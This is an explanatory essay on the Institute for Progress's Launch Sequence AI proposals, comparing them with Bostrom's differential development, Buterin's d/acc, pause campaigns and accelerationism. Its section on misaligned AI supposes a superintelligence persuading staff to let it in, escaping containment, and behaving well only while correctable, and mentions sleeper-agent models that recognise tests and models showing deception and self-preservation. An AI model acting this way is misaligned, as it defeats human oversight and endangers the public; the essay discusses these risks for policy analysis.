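# The Launch Sequence and the case for defensive acceleration in AI policy

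## The Launch Sequence and its case for shaping AI progress

The Launch Sequence is a collection of proposals for AI projects that the Institute for Progress (IFP) published in August 2025 and reopened to new ideas in January 2026. IFP is a non-partisan think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on innovation policy, including AI, research funding, skilled immigration, housing and the electricity grid. It was newly founded when the Federation of American Scientists announced a joint project with it in January 2022 (FAS, 2022), and it had a team of 35 by May 2026 (IFP, 2026). Foundations such as the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Open Philanthropy fund its work, and it takes no donations from corporations or foreign governments.

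IFP's *The Launch Sequence* collects concrete plans for projects that the United States needs for a world with advanced AI but that nobody will build fast enough unprompted. IFP invited scientists, engineers and policy researchers to contribute the plans. A project qualified if commercial incentives made it unlikely to happen, if a team could finish it or fully set it up by 2030, and if the rapid advance of AI made it particularly important. The original set has sixteen proposals, nine on science and seven on security.

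| Group | Proposal | Authors | What the project would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Benchmarking for Breakthroughs | Séb Krier, Zhengdong Wang | Set challenges and tests that draw AI developers towards national priorities |
| Science | Using X-Labs to Unleash AI-Driven Scientific Breakthroughs | Caleb Watney | Change science funding to suit large AI projects |
| Science | The Replication Engine | Abel Brodeur, Bruno Barbarioli | Automate the replication of published studies |
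| Science | Scaling Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs | Charles Yang | Test AI-designed materials in automated laboratories |
| Science | Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI | Andrew Trask, Lacey Strahm | Open up data that AI developers cannot now reach |
| Science | Teaching AI How Science Actually Works | Ben Reinhardt | Fund laboratories that generate real-world data for AI |
| Science | Mapping the Brain for Alignment | Adam Marblestone, Andrew Payne | Map the wiring of mammal brains |
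| Science | A Million-Peptide Database to Defeat Antibiotic Resistance | Maxwell Tabarrok | Build the data to train a model that finds antibiotics |
| Science | Biotech's Lost Archive | Ruxandra Teslo | Release what the US drug regulator knows about failed drugs |
| Security | Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics | Simon Grimm | Generate genetic data that lets AI spot new outbreaks |
| Security | Operation Patchlight | Miles Brundage | Give defenders the better of AI in cybersecurity |
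| Security | The Great Refactor | Herbie Bradley, Girish Sastry | Harden open-source code automatically |
| Security | A Sprint Toward Security Level 5 | Sella Nevo | Protect American AI from hostile states |
| Security | Preventing AI Sleeper Agents | Evan Miyazono | Run a Defense Department effort to attack and defend AI models |
| Security | The Infinity Project | Patrick Shafto | Use AI and mathematics to prove critical systems correct |
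| Security | Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification | Nora Ammann, David Dalrymple | Build checks on the use of AI into the hardware |

The projects vary widely. The Great Refactor is close to maintenance work, using AI to remove the memory errors that attackers exploit in widely used open-source programs. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne want $150 million over five years to map, cell by cell, the brains of five small mammals with contrasting social instincts, because nobody has a wiring diagram of the reward circuits that make mammals mostly cooperative. Defensive acceleration means speeding up technologies that protect people, so that they arrive before or alongside the threats they counter. The seven security proposals fit that definition reasonably well, but most of the other nine aim to speed up technologies for their benefits rather than for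 protection.

### The argument of the foreword

*Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to the collection, makes the case for building such things on purpose (Fist, Burga and Hwang, 2025). It begins with markets, then draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and on Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum.

A market failure occurs when private incentives leave undone something whose total benefit to everyone exceeds its cost. That something is often a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and which its maker cannot easily withhold from people who haven't paid. Because makers can't charge properly for public goods, they produce too few of them. Fist and colleagues put much of science in this category, including automated replication and tests of treatments that no one can patent. They add research that is simply risky and expensive to start,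 and obstacles that have little to do with markets, such as slow drug approval and datasets stuck in old government computer systems.

The clearest worked example is IFP's *The Deliverome Project* (2026), which joined the collection in May 2026 and is about targeted medicines. These medicines have a payload, which acts on the diseased cell, and a vehicle, which carries the payload there and finds the cell by latching on to a protein on its surface. AI is speeding up the design of both parts, but that helps less than it should while nobody knows which surface proteins are found only on the right cells and also pull their cargo inside quickly. Antibody-drug conjugates are one large class of these medicines, and more than 80% of those in development target the same 11 proteins.

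A good map of the surface proteins would help every drug company, but any one company has little reason to pay for it, because rivals could use the findings to build slightly better molecules. Start-ups have to show investors a drug candidate and some intellectual property soon. University laboratories lack the scale, and they get more credit for publishing new discoveries than for building shared infrastructure. So the project's founders, Becca Carlson and Bobby Hollingsworth, set up a nonprofit to make the map and give it away. They plan to spend more than $35 million over five years, of which the Astera Institute, a science funder, has put up $5 million. Their proposal also cites a finding by the economist Matteo Tranchero that published datasets linking genes to diseases raised private investment in the targets they flagged, but that about a third of the investment went to false positives,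 so the quality of a public dataset matters as much as its openness.

The Launch Sequence makes a similar argument about risk. A company that sells coding agents earns money when they write software, but the public bears much of the loss if someone uses them to attack critical infrastructure. IFP acknowledges in the foreword that AI companies have some reason to prevent misuse, but worries that the possible harm far exceeds what any of them would sensibly spend on prevention. IFP (2025) had described one cause of this gap five months earlier, in a comment on the government's planned AI Action Plan. Because developers are racing each other, one that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind those that had not. Fist and colleagues estimate that technical research on misuse (people using AI to cause harm) and misalignment (AI systems causing harm by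 pursuing goals their makers did not intend) accounts for about 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year.

These two failures have different remedies. If a public good is missing, somebody can pay for it and publish it. If a company imposes risk on other people, an economist would also consider making the company bear the cost, through liability, a tax or regulation. The foreword has little on those options beyond its agreement with critics who find the licensing of large models brittle. The case for public spending on defences is reasonable, but the market-failure argument is not by itself a reason to prefer spending to rules.

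Governments could do little to shape AI progress if capabilities arrived in a fixed order. Fist and colleagues therefore emphasise path dependence, meaning that the order and place of early developments shape what comes later. They give three reasons to expect a lot of it in AI. First, today's strongest models are general-purpose, so they have a large range of good and bad applications. Second, many dangerous capabilities have a protective use. For example, an AI system that can break into a computer can also find the vulnerability and patch it. Third, AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful and slow physical processes don't hold it back. The practical argument rests on this third reason. If data and bottlenecks help decide which capabilities come first, then anyone who supplies a dataset or clears a bottleneck can change the order, and might move a defence ahead of the matching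 attack.

This seems right as far as it goes, but the history Fist and colleagues cite also weakens their case. Google developed the transformer, the design behind almost all leading AI models, out of work on better search results, and the chips that train those models descend from video-game hardware. Both are good examples of path dependence, but nobody was aiming for these results, and the foreword uses them to show how hard technology is to forecast. If early events matter enormously and no one can tell which ones, a government can influence the path of technology but has little idea where to intervene.

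A general-purpose model that can find software flaws helps attackers and defenders at the same time, so developing it faster gives neither side an advantage. A government can still influence the conditions around the model, including who gets access first, which datasets exist, and how quickly fixes reach the machines that need them.

Fist and colleagues conclude that the United States should steer AI progress, partly because it is well placed to do so. Together with its allies, it holds the advantage across much of the AI supply chain, and in 2024 it attracted more than ten times as much private AI investment as any other country. They also see China, with its AI-enabled surveillance, as the alternative, and think no other democracy is strong enough to take over. In their view, export controls can preserve the US lead only for a while, so the US should use that time to shape the technology.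 A reader could accept their points about markets and path dependence and still want a group of countries to do this work.

### Four principles

The Launch Sequence proposes four principles for steering AI progress: use the "jagged frontier" of AI, account for what is lost when progress stalls, redesign scientific institutions, and adapt to uncertainty while trying to reduce it.

The jagged frontier is the uneven advance of AI, which is strong in some fields and weak in others. Early in 2024, about 5% of American businesses used AI. That same year, an AI model led to a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and Google reported that AI generated more than a quarter of the new code it accepted. Fist and colleagues think the unevenness is partly predictable. AI advances quickly in a field if people can easily turn the field's knowledge into text or other data for a model, check proposed solutions fast, and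 use the results without long delay. Programming and parts of mathematics meet these conditions well, while particle physics meets them poorly because accelerators produce its data slowly and expensively.

The same tests help predict where new dangers will appear and whether attackers or defenders will move faster, so the right policy varies by field. The foreword suggests that speeding up defence may be enough for cybersecurity, but for parts of biology it also calls for nonproliferation, which means keeping a dangerous capability from most people.

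Monitoring frontier AI closely can also give people more time to prepare defences. The adaptation buffer is the period between the first sign of a new AI capability and its wide availability. The first sign might come from a benchmark, or from a model that a developer is using internally and has not released. If an early version of a model showed new skill at designing pathogens, for example, people could stockpile protective equipment and monitor wastewater for unfamiliar germs before other models with the same skill spread. The length of the buffer depends on how early somebody notices the capability and how slowly it spreads, and the buffer helps only if an institution is ready to act on the warning. In May 2026 IFP reported that the capabilities of two new models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, had caught federal agencies "flat-footed" over the potential for AI-enabled cyberattacks. It estimated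 that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body responsible for anticipating such developments, needed at least $84 million a year and had about $15 million.

Sometimes it makes sense to wait for the frontier of AI capabilities to advance. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as its specification requires. Fist and colleagues judged in 2025 that doing this for all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that better AI could suddenly make it affordable. The sensible preparation in the meantime is to measure progress and fix slow government procurement, so that agencies can buy the new software as soon as it exists. Governments can also advance the frontier in chosen areas, for instance by releasing scientific data that now sits on hard drives in agencies and universities.

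In the foreword, Fist and colleagues argue that many policies for AI risk ignore the people whom delayed medicines would have saved. Their point about institutions is more original. American researchers can wait up to 20 months for a grant, and the foreword reports that lead investigators spend almost half their grant-funded working time on the paperwork. If AI makes research more productive, each month of waiting will hold back more work. Fist and colleagues therefore want agencies to use flexible contracts and to give block grants to organisations like the Arc Institute, a nonprofit that combines large shared infrastructure with team research.

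The advice about uncertainty is in slight tension with the jagged frontier, which is a method of forecasting. The two are compatible if the forecasts are short-range and someone keeps checking them. The foreword recommends roughly this approach, with better measurement of AI capabilities and plans that change with the results. It also argues that an agenda based on uncertain predictions needs political support from people with different reasons to like it, as the CHIPS and Science Act had when it combined semiconductor supply with basic research.

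### Three precedents

IFP's foreword offers three American precedents as evidence that a government can do this. None is quite an example of a defence built in advance, though one comes closer than it first appears.

Nuclear nonproliferation is the example furthest from defensive acceleration, because it restricted a weapon that already existed and did not protect anyone from the weapon's effects. President Roosevelt classified fission research in 1942, and the US later worked to keep the bomb from spreading. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that as many as 20 countries might have nuclear weapons by the end of 1964. France and China acquired them in that period, and four more countries have since. Fist and colleagues credit decades of American and allied effort with limiting the spread. They may well be right, but the failed forecast is weak evidence for that, since the forecasters could also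 have overestimated how many countries wanted a bomb.

The foreword classes the Human Genome Project as "selective acceleration", and it wasn't a defence in the ordinary sense either. But its timing is the most instructive of the three. According to Fist and colleagues, the government saw the drawbacks of private patents on genetic sequences and sped up public sequencing, and the resulting data helped prevent broad patents on raw sequences. The project also spent about 5% of its resources on ethical, legal and social questions, and that work helped win protection against discrimination in health insurance. In this case, the government foresaw a harm and acted ahead of it. But the harm was commercial and legal, and no attacker was searching for a way around the remedy, as a hacker or a bioterrorist would.

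Operation Warp Speed is the only one of the three that the foreword calls defensive acceleration. The first Trump administration combined purchase guarantees and other market incentives with faster regulation, and a COVID-19 vaccine took nine months to develop, more than ten times the normal speed. By then the pandemic had been under way for most of a year. Warp Speed shows how fast a government can bring a defence forward once a threat is visible and killing people, which is also when money and political will are easiest to find. The earlier research on mRNA vaccines is a better precedent. Scientists had worked on them for decades before 2020, and without that work nine months would not have been enough. They had developed a general platform rather than a defence against this particular virus. That suggests backing defences that work against many threats, so that a government doesn't have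 to guess which threat will come.

### The collection since January 2026

The original proposals mainly addressed the US government. By January 2026, large amounts of private money were arriving. The OpenAI Foundation had committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", and the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative was turning most of its giving towards AI projects in medicine. Funders and officials were asking IFP what to spend money on, so on 23 January it issued a new request for proposals. This time it looked for projects that could go ahead on philanthropic support alone, and promised to vet plans more thoroughly and to match authors with funders and project leaders.

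Anyone can now send a pitch of 200 to 400 words at any time. IFP develops the ones it selects into published plans over 8 to 14 weeks, and authors receive a $10,000 honorarium. Pitches must still address a market failure, though the test has widened slightly to include gaps in policy. The advisory panel that helps vet them includes Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, the geneticist George Church, and both the head and the founding chair of ARIA, Britain's agency for ambitious research. IFP still takes no corporate donations, but this phase brings it closer to the AI industry than the first did.

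The request also added adapting institutions as a third aim, alongside science and security. IFP has in mind tools that help governments act faster, credentials that let people prove online that they are human without giving up their privacy, and ways for people to keep economic and political leverage if AI takes over much of their work. IFP admits that it does not know which proposals for the last of these are most promising. The new aim widens the idea of a defence from a vaccine or a software patch to almost anything that keeps a society working under strain, which makes it harder to say when a defence is finished.

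By the start of September 2026, IFP had added only one project, the Deliverome. In November it published a plan to link the activity of brain cells to their types, which is close to an idea in the January request, but it listed the plan under emerging technology and not as part of the collection. In September, the security group, which makes the case for defensive acceleration, still consisted of the seven proposals from August 2025.

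## What it takes from differential technological development and d/acc

In its foreword, IFP names differential technology development and defensive accelerationism (d/acc) among the ideas it applies to AI. Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development more than twenty years ago because he doubted that bans on dangerous technologies would hold. Vitalik Buterin reworked the idea as d/acc in 2023 because he worried that whoever took charge of preventing a disaster might cause one themselves.

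### Bostrom's principle

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a paper on threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, argues that probably nobody can prevent the development of a technology that is feasible and could make a lot of money. The world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could kill everyone.

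People can change how fast each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. So he recommended delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom was serious about delaying dangerous technology. He expected the destructive machines to be easier to build than a defence against them, which would leave everyone vulnerable for a time. During that period he wanted strict, closely monitored limits on the technology needed to make them, and he was prepared to support the use of force against countries that refused to accept those limits.

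He also put superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, among the technologies to speed up. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that it could help build defences against tiny machines, while the machines would do little to make superintelligence safer. The same principle can therefore support speeding AI up or slowing it down, depending on how someone expects the technologies to affect each other.

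Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues worked out the principle more fully in a 2022 preprint, which they published in 2024 as "risk-sensitive innovation". They describe three kinds of technology that lower risk. Safety technologies make the dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies protect people from its effects, and substitutes provide the same benefit in a less risky way. For coal power, these might be carbon-capture equipment, a sea wall and a solar panel. The approach requires that someone can foresee a technology's effects well enough and that someone can change its timing. They think that both conditions sometimes hold, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely.

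### What IFP adds and what it plays down

IFP misreads Bostrom's definition when it says that the original idea focuses "solely" on the risks of new technologies and so neglects their benefits. Bostrom wanted to speed up beneficial technologies in general, with special weight on the protective ones. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of emphasis. Bostrom suggested as a rule of thumb that people acting for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential disaster, and a new medicine that doesn't affect that chance counts for little under this rule. The version by Sandbrink and colleagues is also mainly about reducing risk.

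IFP adds humanitarian research as an equal priority. It cites Jacob Trefethen, a global health grantmaker, whose list of medical technologies includes malaria vaccines and a tuberculosis vaccine for adults. Together, the technologies on his list would save about 3.6 million lives a year. All of them are achievable, but they probably won't be available within five years. Part of IFP's argument is that nobody knows how bad the new risks from AI will be, so the problems people already have may turn out to be the most important.

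That is a good reason to count known deaths heavily, but a funder still needs a way to choose between a tuberculosis vaccine and a system for detecting new pathogens. Bostrom's rule would at least provide one. IFP's test of market failure might not, because it identifies work that companies neglect, and both projects could pass.

IFP says much less about delay. It supports export controls, and it supports nonproliferation for some biological capabilities, which includes having DNA-synthesis companies check what their customers order. But it thinks an instinct for nonproliferation has led safety researchers to neglect defences for a world where dangerous capabilities spread quickly. None of the sixteen original proposals is meant to slow AI capabilities in general.

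If the only aim is to have a defence ready before the matching threat, delaying the threat by a year works as well as finishing the defence a year sooner. But delaying general-purpose AI would also delay the medicines that IFP hopes it will produce, while keeping pathogen-design tools out of most hands would deprive the public of fairly little. IFP's selective use of delay makes sense given this difference, but it is harder to defend when the danger comes from the general-purpose model itself.

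### Buterin's d/acc

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen called for faster technological progress through markets. Buterin agreed that technology has brought enormous benefits and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. But he thought the direction of progress matters too, and that pursuing profit won't automatically lead in the right direction.

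Buterin took his evidence from the environment. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restrict the chemicals that damage it, and solar panels improved so much because people worried about the climate spent decades working on them and paying for the research. His examples therefore support slowing some things down as well as speeding others up.

The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin credits the literature on differential technology development, including the 2022 preprint, and describes d/acc as a rebranding of that idea with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

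He divides defence into four domains, two physical and two digital. The physical ones are large-scale protection, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected during the war, and protection against disease, such as air filters, rapid tests and vaccines. He separates the digital ones by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Stopping someone from hacking into another person's wallet is cyber defence, because everyone agrees that the hacker is a thief. People agree much less about who is spreading falsehoods, and he calls the tools for that problem info defence. He admires one of these tools, Community Notes, which shows corrections on the social network X that users from across the political spectrum have approved.

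Buterin links defence to decentralisation by arguing that free societies do best where attacking them is difficult. Switzerland leaves a lot of power to its cantons and to referendums, and he thinks its mountains help explain how it has survived. In his account, the open Eurasian steppes had the opposite effect. This is thin evidence, because Afghanistan is also mountainous but is not a free society.

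His argument about how groups make decisions is better. People find it much harder to agree on punishing harm than on rewarding good work. He saw this while advising Gitcoin Grants, which funds Ethereum-related projects partly according to how many people donate to them. Many people hated his proposal to let them pay to *reduce* a project's funding. Large groups make such decisions badly, so even quite democratic organisations often leave them to a small board. A good defence can make the decision unnecessary. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers if computers are hard to break into, and less reason to go after people for spreading a disease if vaccines arrive quickly.

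Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that keeping only part of this combination causes problems. Some people want decentralised acceleration without a preference for defence, which is close to effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that technology should advance as fast as possible with little steering. Buterin thinks this approach might prevent one group from taking over at first, but where attack is easy, it leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who seizes power and keeps it. He also sees no good answer in it to the risk that AI will disempower humans altogether.

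Others want defence and don't mind centralised control, but the central authority may itself be the source of the danger. Buterin points to COVID-19, which he thinks may have come from research that several governments funded, and to the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the virus is airborne.

A third group wants decentralised defence but would rather slow technology down. Buterin objects that slowing down would sacrifice the benefits of growth and let anyone who cheated get ahead. He accepts that restraint can work for a while, as it has with nuclear weapons, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

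The 2025 essay also moved d/acc closer to IFP's later position on humanitarian research. Buterin added a second aim, helping people to "thrive" as well as survive, and argued that the same tools often do both. Solar panels and batteries, for example, support clean growth and provide power when a central grid fails. IFP's support for humanitarian research doesn't depend on this overlap, because IFP would fund a useful medicine even if it didn't protect anyone from a new technology.

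### What to do if there is too little time

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said the world could build all these defences if it had fifty years, but AI might match human abilities within three years and far exceed them three years after that. In that case, someone would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered only vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence.

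He remained cautious about regulation. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers to test models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their armed forces from safety rules, and he considers militaries the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe.

Buterin's first proposal was liability, which lets people who suffer harm sue whoever is responsible. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI system does. This would encourage developers to sell tools that people direct instead of autonomous systems, because users could safely take responsibility for such tools. In Sandbrink's terms, these tools are a substitute. Many users couldn't pay for a large disaster, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as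 a service.

Buterin's most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A hospital or power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers, whoever had built the AI. This would encourage the defences that d/acc calls for, though it might seem harsh to hold the victim of a break-in liable. Buterin admits that liability does little to constrain armies. It is also weak against the worst outcomes, since no company could pay for the damage and the courts might not survive.

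If he were convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would build the capability for a "soft pause", which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Each industrial AI chip would contain a component that let it keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would authorize every chip, so nobody could keep one country's machines running while the others stopped. Laptops and other consumer devices would be exempt.

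This design is attractive because it would barely affect developers until somebody used it, and because it would make it hard to exempt an army. But it fits oddly with a philosophy about spreading power. The chips need all three signatures, so any one of the bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. Requiring two of the three would reduce that danger but make a pause harder to start. Manufacturers would also need to start installing the component years ahead, so that most of the world's AI chips had it before the emergency.

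Buterin chose hardware because the quality of AI has depended heavily on computing power through several generations of the technology. A proportional cut should stay useful for longer than a fixed threshold like SB 1047's, although a tenfold gain in efficiency would still cancel a 90% reduction. He regards the pause as a stopgap that would give time to build defences, since he expects laptops to trail supercomputers by about five years. He writes that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency, which might be nearly true of fixing software but seems very optimistic for installing air filters in most of the world's buildings.

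Buterin has kept to this position. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin replied that building the pause button would be better than slowing AI immediately, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call To Pause AI Data* (2025). Coinspeaker (2026) reported that by February 2026 he was warning about the speed of work towards human-level AI and wanted Ethereum to help steer it towards decentralised uses.

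### Who should hold the lead

Buterin's latest essay is about whether anyone should be trusted with a head start. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) had defended a fallback plan in case the world fails to agree on a global pause. AI companies that take safety seriously would get as far ahead as possible, then pause together for as long as their lead allowed. They would use the pause to make their AI safe and release it just before a less careful rival caught up. Alexander calls this Plan C and admits it is dangerous.

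Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, finds the plan more thoughtful than openly nationalistic calls for America to win, but thinks the two are the same in practice, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys build dangerous AI quickly so that the bad guys don't get there first. His moral test is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved this way. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports his argument that if several laboratories did, each could see the others' decisions as dangerous and an arms race would follow. His alternative combines openly available models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. He has only medium confidence in all of this.

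Open models would give many people good defensive tools, but they would also shrink the adaptation buffer, because a model's capabilities become widely available the day its developer publishes it for anyone to download. A soft pause couldn't recall a published model, though it would limit how many copies people could run.

Buterin has some evidence that other people share his distrust. In 2023 he ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single group. He reported that a majority chose delay in all nine, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents preferred the kind of slowdown that d/acc generally tries to avoid, though they were not a representative sample of the public.

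IFP's position shares features with both Bostrom's and Buterin's:

| Question | Bostrom | Buterin | IFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should people speed up? | Beneficial technologies, especially protective ones | Defences that also spread power, and tools that help people thrive | Defences and neglected science, on equal terms |
| What should they slow down? | Dangerous technologies, by force if necessary | Industrial AI computing everywhere, in an emergency | Chinese access to advanced AI, and some biological capabilities |
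| How should they treat advanced AI? | Get it early, because it reduces other risks | Be uniquely careful, and prefer tools that people direct | Use it to speed up other technologies, and prepare for its risks |
| Who should lead? | Responsible countries, moving towards international security | No single company or country | The United States |

IFP says it subscribes to Buterin's "basic logic", and it does agree with him on the value of building defences. Its view of leadership is closer to that of Bostrom, who thought that advances useful for both attack and defence were still worth having if responsible countries made them. In 2023 Buterin asked whether enthusiasm for American military technology meant betting everything on the present and future morals of the US government. In 2025 he rejected a plan by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a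 decisive advantage and then more or less force China to accept limits. Buterin wanted any limits to apply to everyone equally. IFP's plan is milder than Aschenbrenner's because it would use the American lead for science and defences, but it still requires some of the same trust in the US government.

IFP warns about top-down control and centralisation, and Buterin shares its dislike of licences for large AI models. But he also objects to one country controlling the technology, so, unlike IFP, he is uneasy about export controls.

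This disagreement matters less for building defences than for imposing limits. If the US government pays to repair open-source software, people in every country get safer software, and it makes little difference to them who paid. The Great Refactor fits d/acc well for that reason, and so does the Deliverome Project's free map of proteins. A sprint to protect American AI from hostile states and a Defense Department programme to test AI models fit less well, given Buterin's views on militaries. For limits, the main question is who controls them. IFP could reply that equal limits require cooperation from China and from international bodies that both governments trust, and that the United States can start on defences without waiting for either.

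All three agree that markets will not pay for enough protection. Bostrom described reductions in existential risk as global public goods in 2002. Buterin adds that d/acc makes the problem worse, since a product with no central point of control is often hard to charge for. He takes seriously the complaint that public funding favours insiders and projects that sound good. His solution is deep funding, in which each juror answers a few narrow questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then fill in the remaining comparisons, and the system gives the most weight to the combination of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

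IFP relies on grants, philanthropists and its advisory panel. This is simpler than Buterin's scheme and can start now, but it lets a small group of well-connected experts choose the projects, which is the kind of process his scheme is meant to replace.

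## How it differs from pausing AI and from unrestricted acceleration

IFP wants the US government to steer AI while developers keep building it. People who want a pause think this does little about the worst danger, AI itself. People who want unrestricted acceleration think that governments steer badly and that the attempt will do more harm than good.

### The case for a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, organised an open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments". It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they did not stop. According to *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026), fears about safety have dominated public debate about AI at least once a year since then. Sinha thinks the language of superintelligence misdirects people's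 concern. Demands to halt AI development have nonetheless grown, from a delay of a few months to a ban with no fixed end.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest case for a pause in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Developers train a modern AI system until it behaves well enough, without directly specifying its goals or understanding much of what it has learned. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence made this way to pursue goals incompatible with human survival.

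They consider a ban in one country useless, because the work would continue elsewhere. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the book's website, summarises the argument: "If anyone builds machine superintelligence, everyone dies, everywhere." The organisers want an international treaty and will schedule a march for one if 100,000 people pledge to come. Some governments might not believe in the danger, so the treaty would need monitoring and enforcement. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the same site, cites the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents.

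A person can support a halt while being much less certain than this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that many people put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and proposes a treaty that would make sense even at those odds. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people began signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

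The calls of 2026 are more urgent. In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". In October Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligence and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that he warned that people who wait may find it is too late to act.

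### When the AI is the adversary

Most of the defences in the Launch Sequence are meant to stop human attackers. If someone uses AI to break into a power company, patching the flaw they used forces them to find another. A misaligned superintelligence could look for flaws that no defender had imagined, or persuade an employee to let it in. It might even be running the company's security. Better vaccines and wastewater monitoring would help against a pathogen it released, but they wouldn't stop it from attacking in another way.

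There may also be only one chance to make advanced AI safe. Buterin wrote in 2023 that version N of a civilisation's technology causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it. Ozone depletion fits this pattern because the damage built up over years and people survived to repair it. If version N kills everyone, nobody will be left to build version N+1. Experience with weaker systems might not help enough either, since an AI system could behave well while people can still correct it and stop behaving well once they can't.

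This argument's strength depends on how much of an advantage extra intelligence gives. If the returns to more computing power fall off quickly, people with weaker but reliable AI, and with most of the world's computers and weapons, could probably contain a system that escaped. Hardened software would help them. But if one system can improve itself far beyond all the others, hardly any of these defences would matter.

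Informed people disagree about which is more likely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in October 2026 that he now thought full recursive self-improvement was more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. The test is good evidence about those agents, but AI agents can change a lot in a year.

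Three of the original sixteen proposals come closest to the problem of misalignment:

- In *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Evan Miyazono wants the Defense Department to organise teams that attack and defend American AI models. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until something triggers hidden behaviour. Tests like these can find a fault but can't show that there are none, and a sufficiently capable model might recognise the test.
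- The brain-mapping project of Marblestone and Payne could help explain why mammals cooperate. The mapping alone would take five years, and somebody would then have to turn the result into a way of training AI.
- Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple want to build checks on the use of AI into the hardware. IFP presents this as a way to build trust and limit misuse, so that AI can spread faster. Similar hardware could also help countries check that others were keeping to a treaty, which makes it the proposal that supporters of a pause could use most.

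None of these three projects would require a developer to stop if the results were bad. IFP accepts that misalignment could soon cause real harm, and notes that models have already surprised researchers with signs of deception and self-preservation. But the remedy it proposes is more research, and it chose projects that somebody could finish or set up by 2030, which is also when Coxon's decade ends. A supporter of a pause could fund all three and still think they leave the main problem unsolved.

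### The case for unrestricted acceleration

Andreessen's 2023 manifesto and effective accelerationism start from the view that nobody can know the best uses of a technology in advance. Markets let thousands of people try different uses and stop paying for the ones that fail. IFP's own account of AI's history supports this, since no official planned for video-game chips and work on better search results to lead to modern AI.

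Governments also have a poor record of regulating new technology early. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI reject the hands-off position but describe its appeal fairly. They write that heavy regulation made nuclear power too expensive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that nuclear power could have prevented. They add that the US government did better when it left the early internet alone than when it regulated home taping in 1992, with a law that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete.

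Andreessen wrote that slowing AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and compared such deaths to murder. That is an exaggeration, but regulators do have an incentive to be too cautious. People notice the victims of a product approved too soon, but rarely notice those who died waiting for one.

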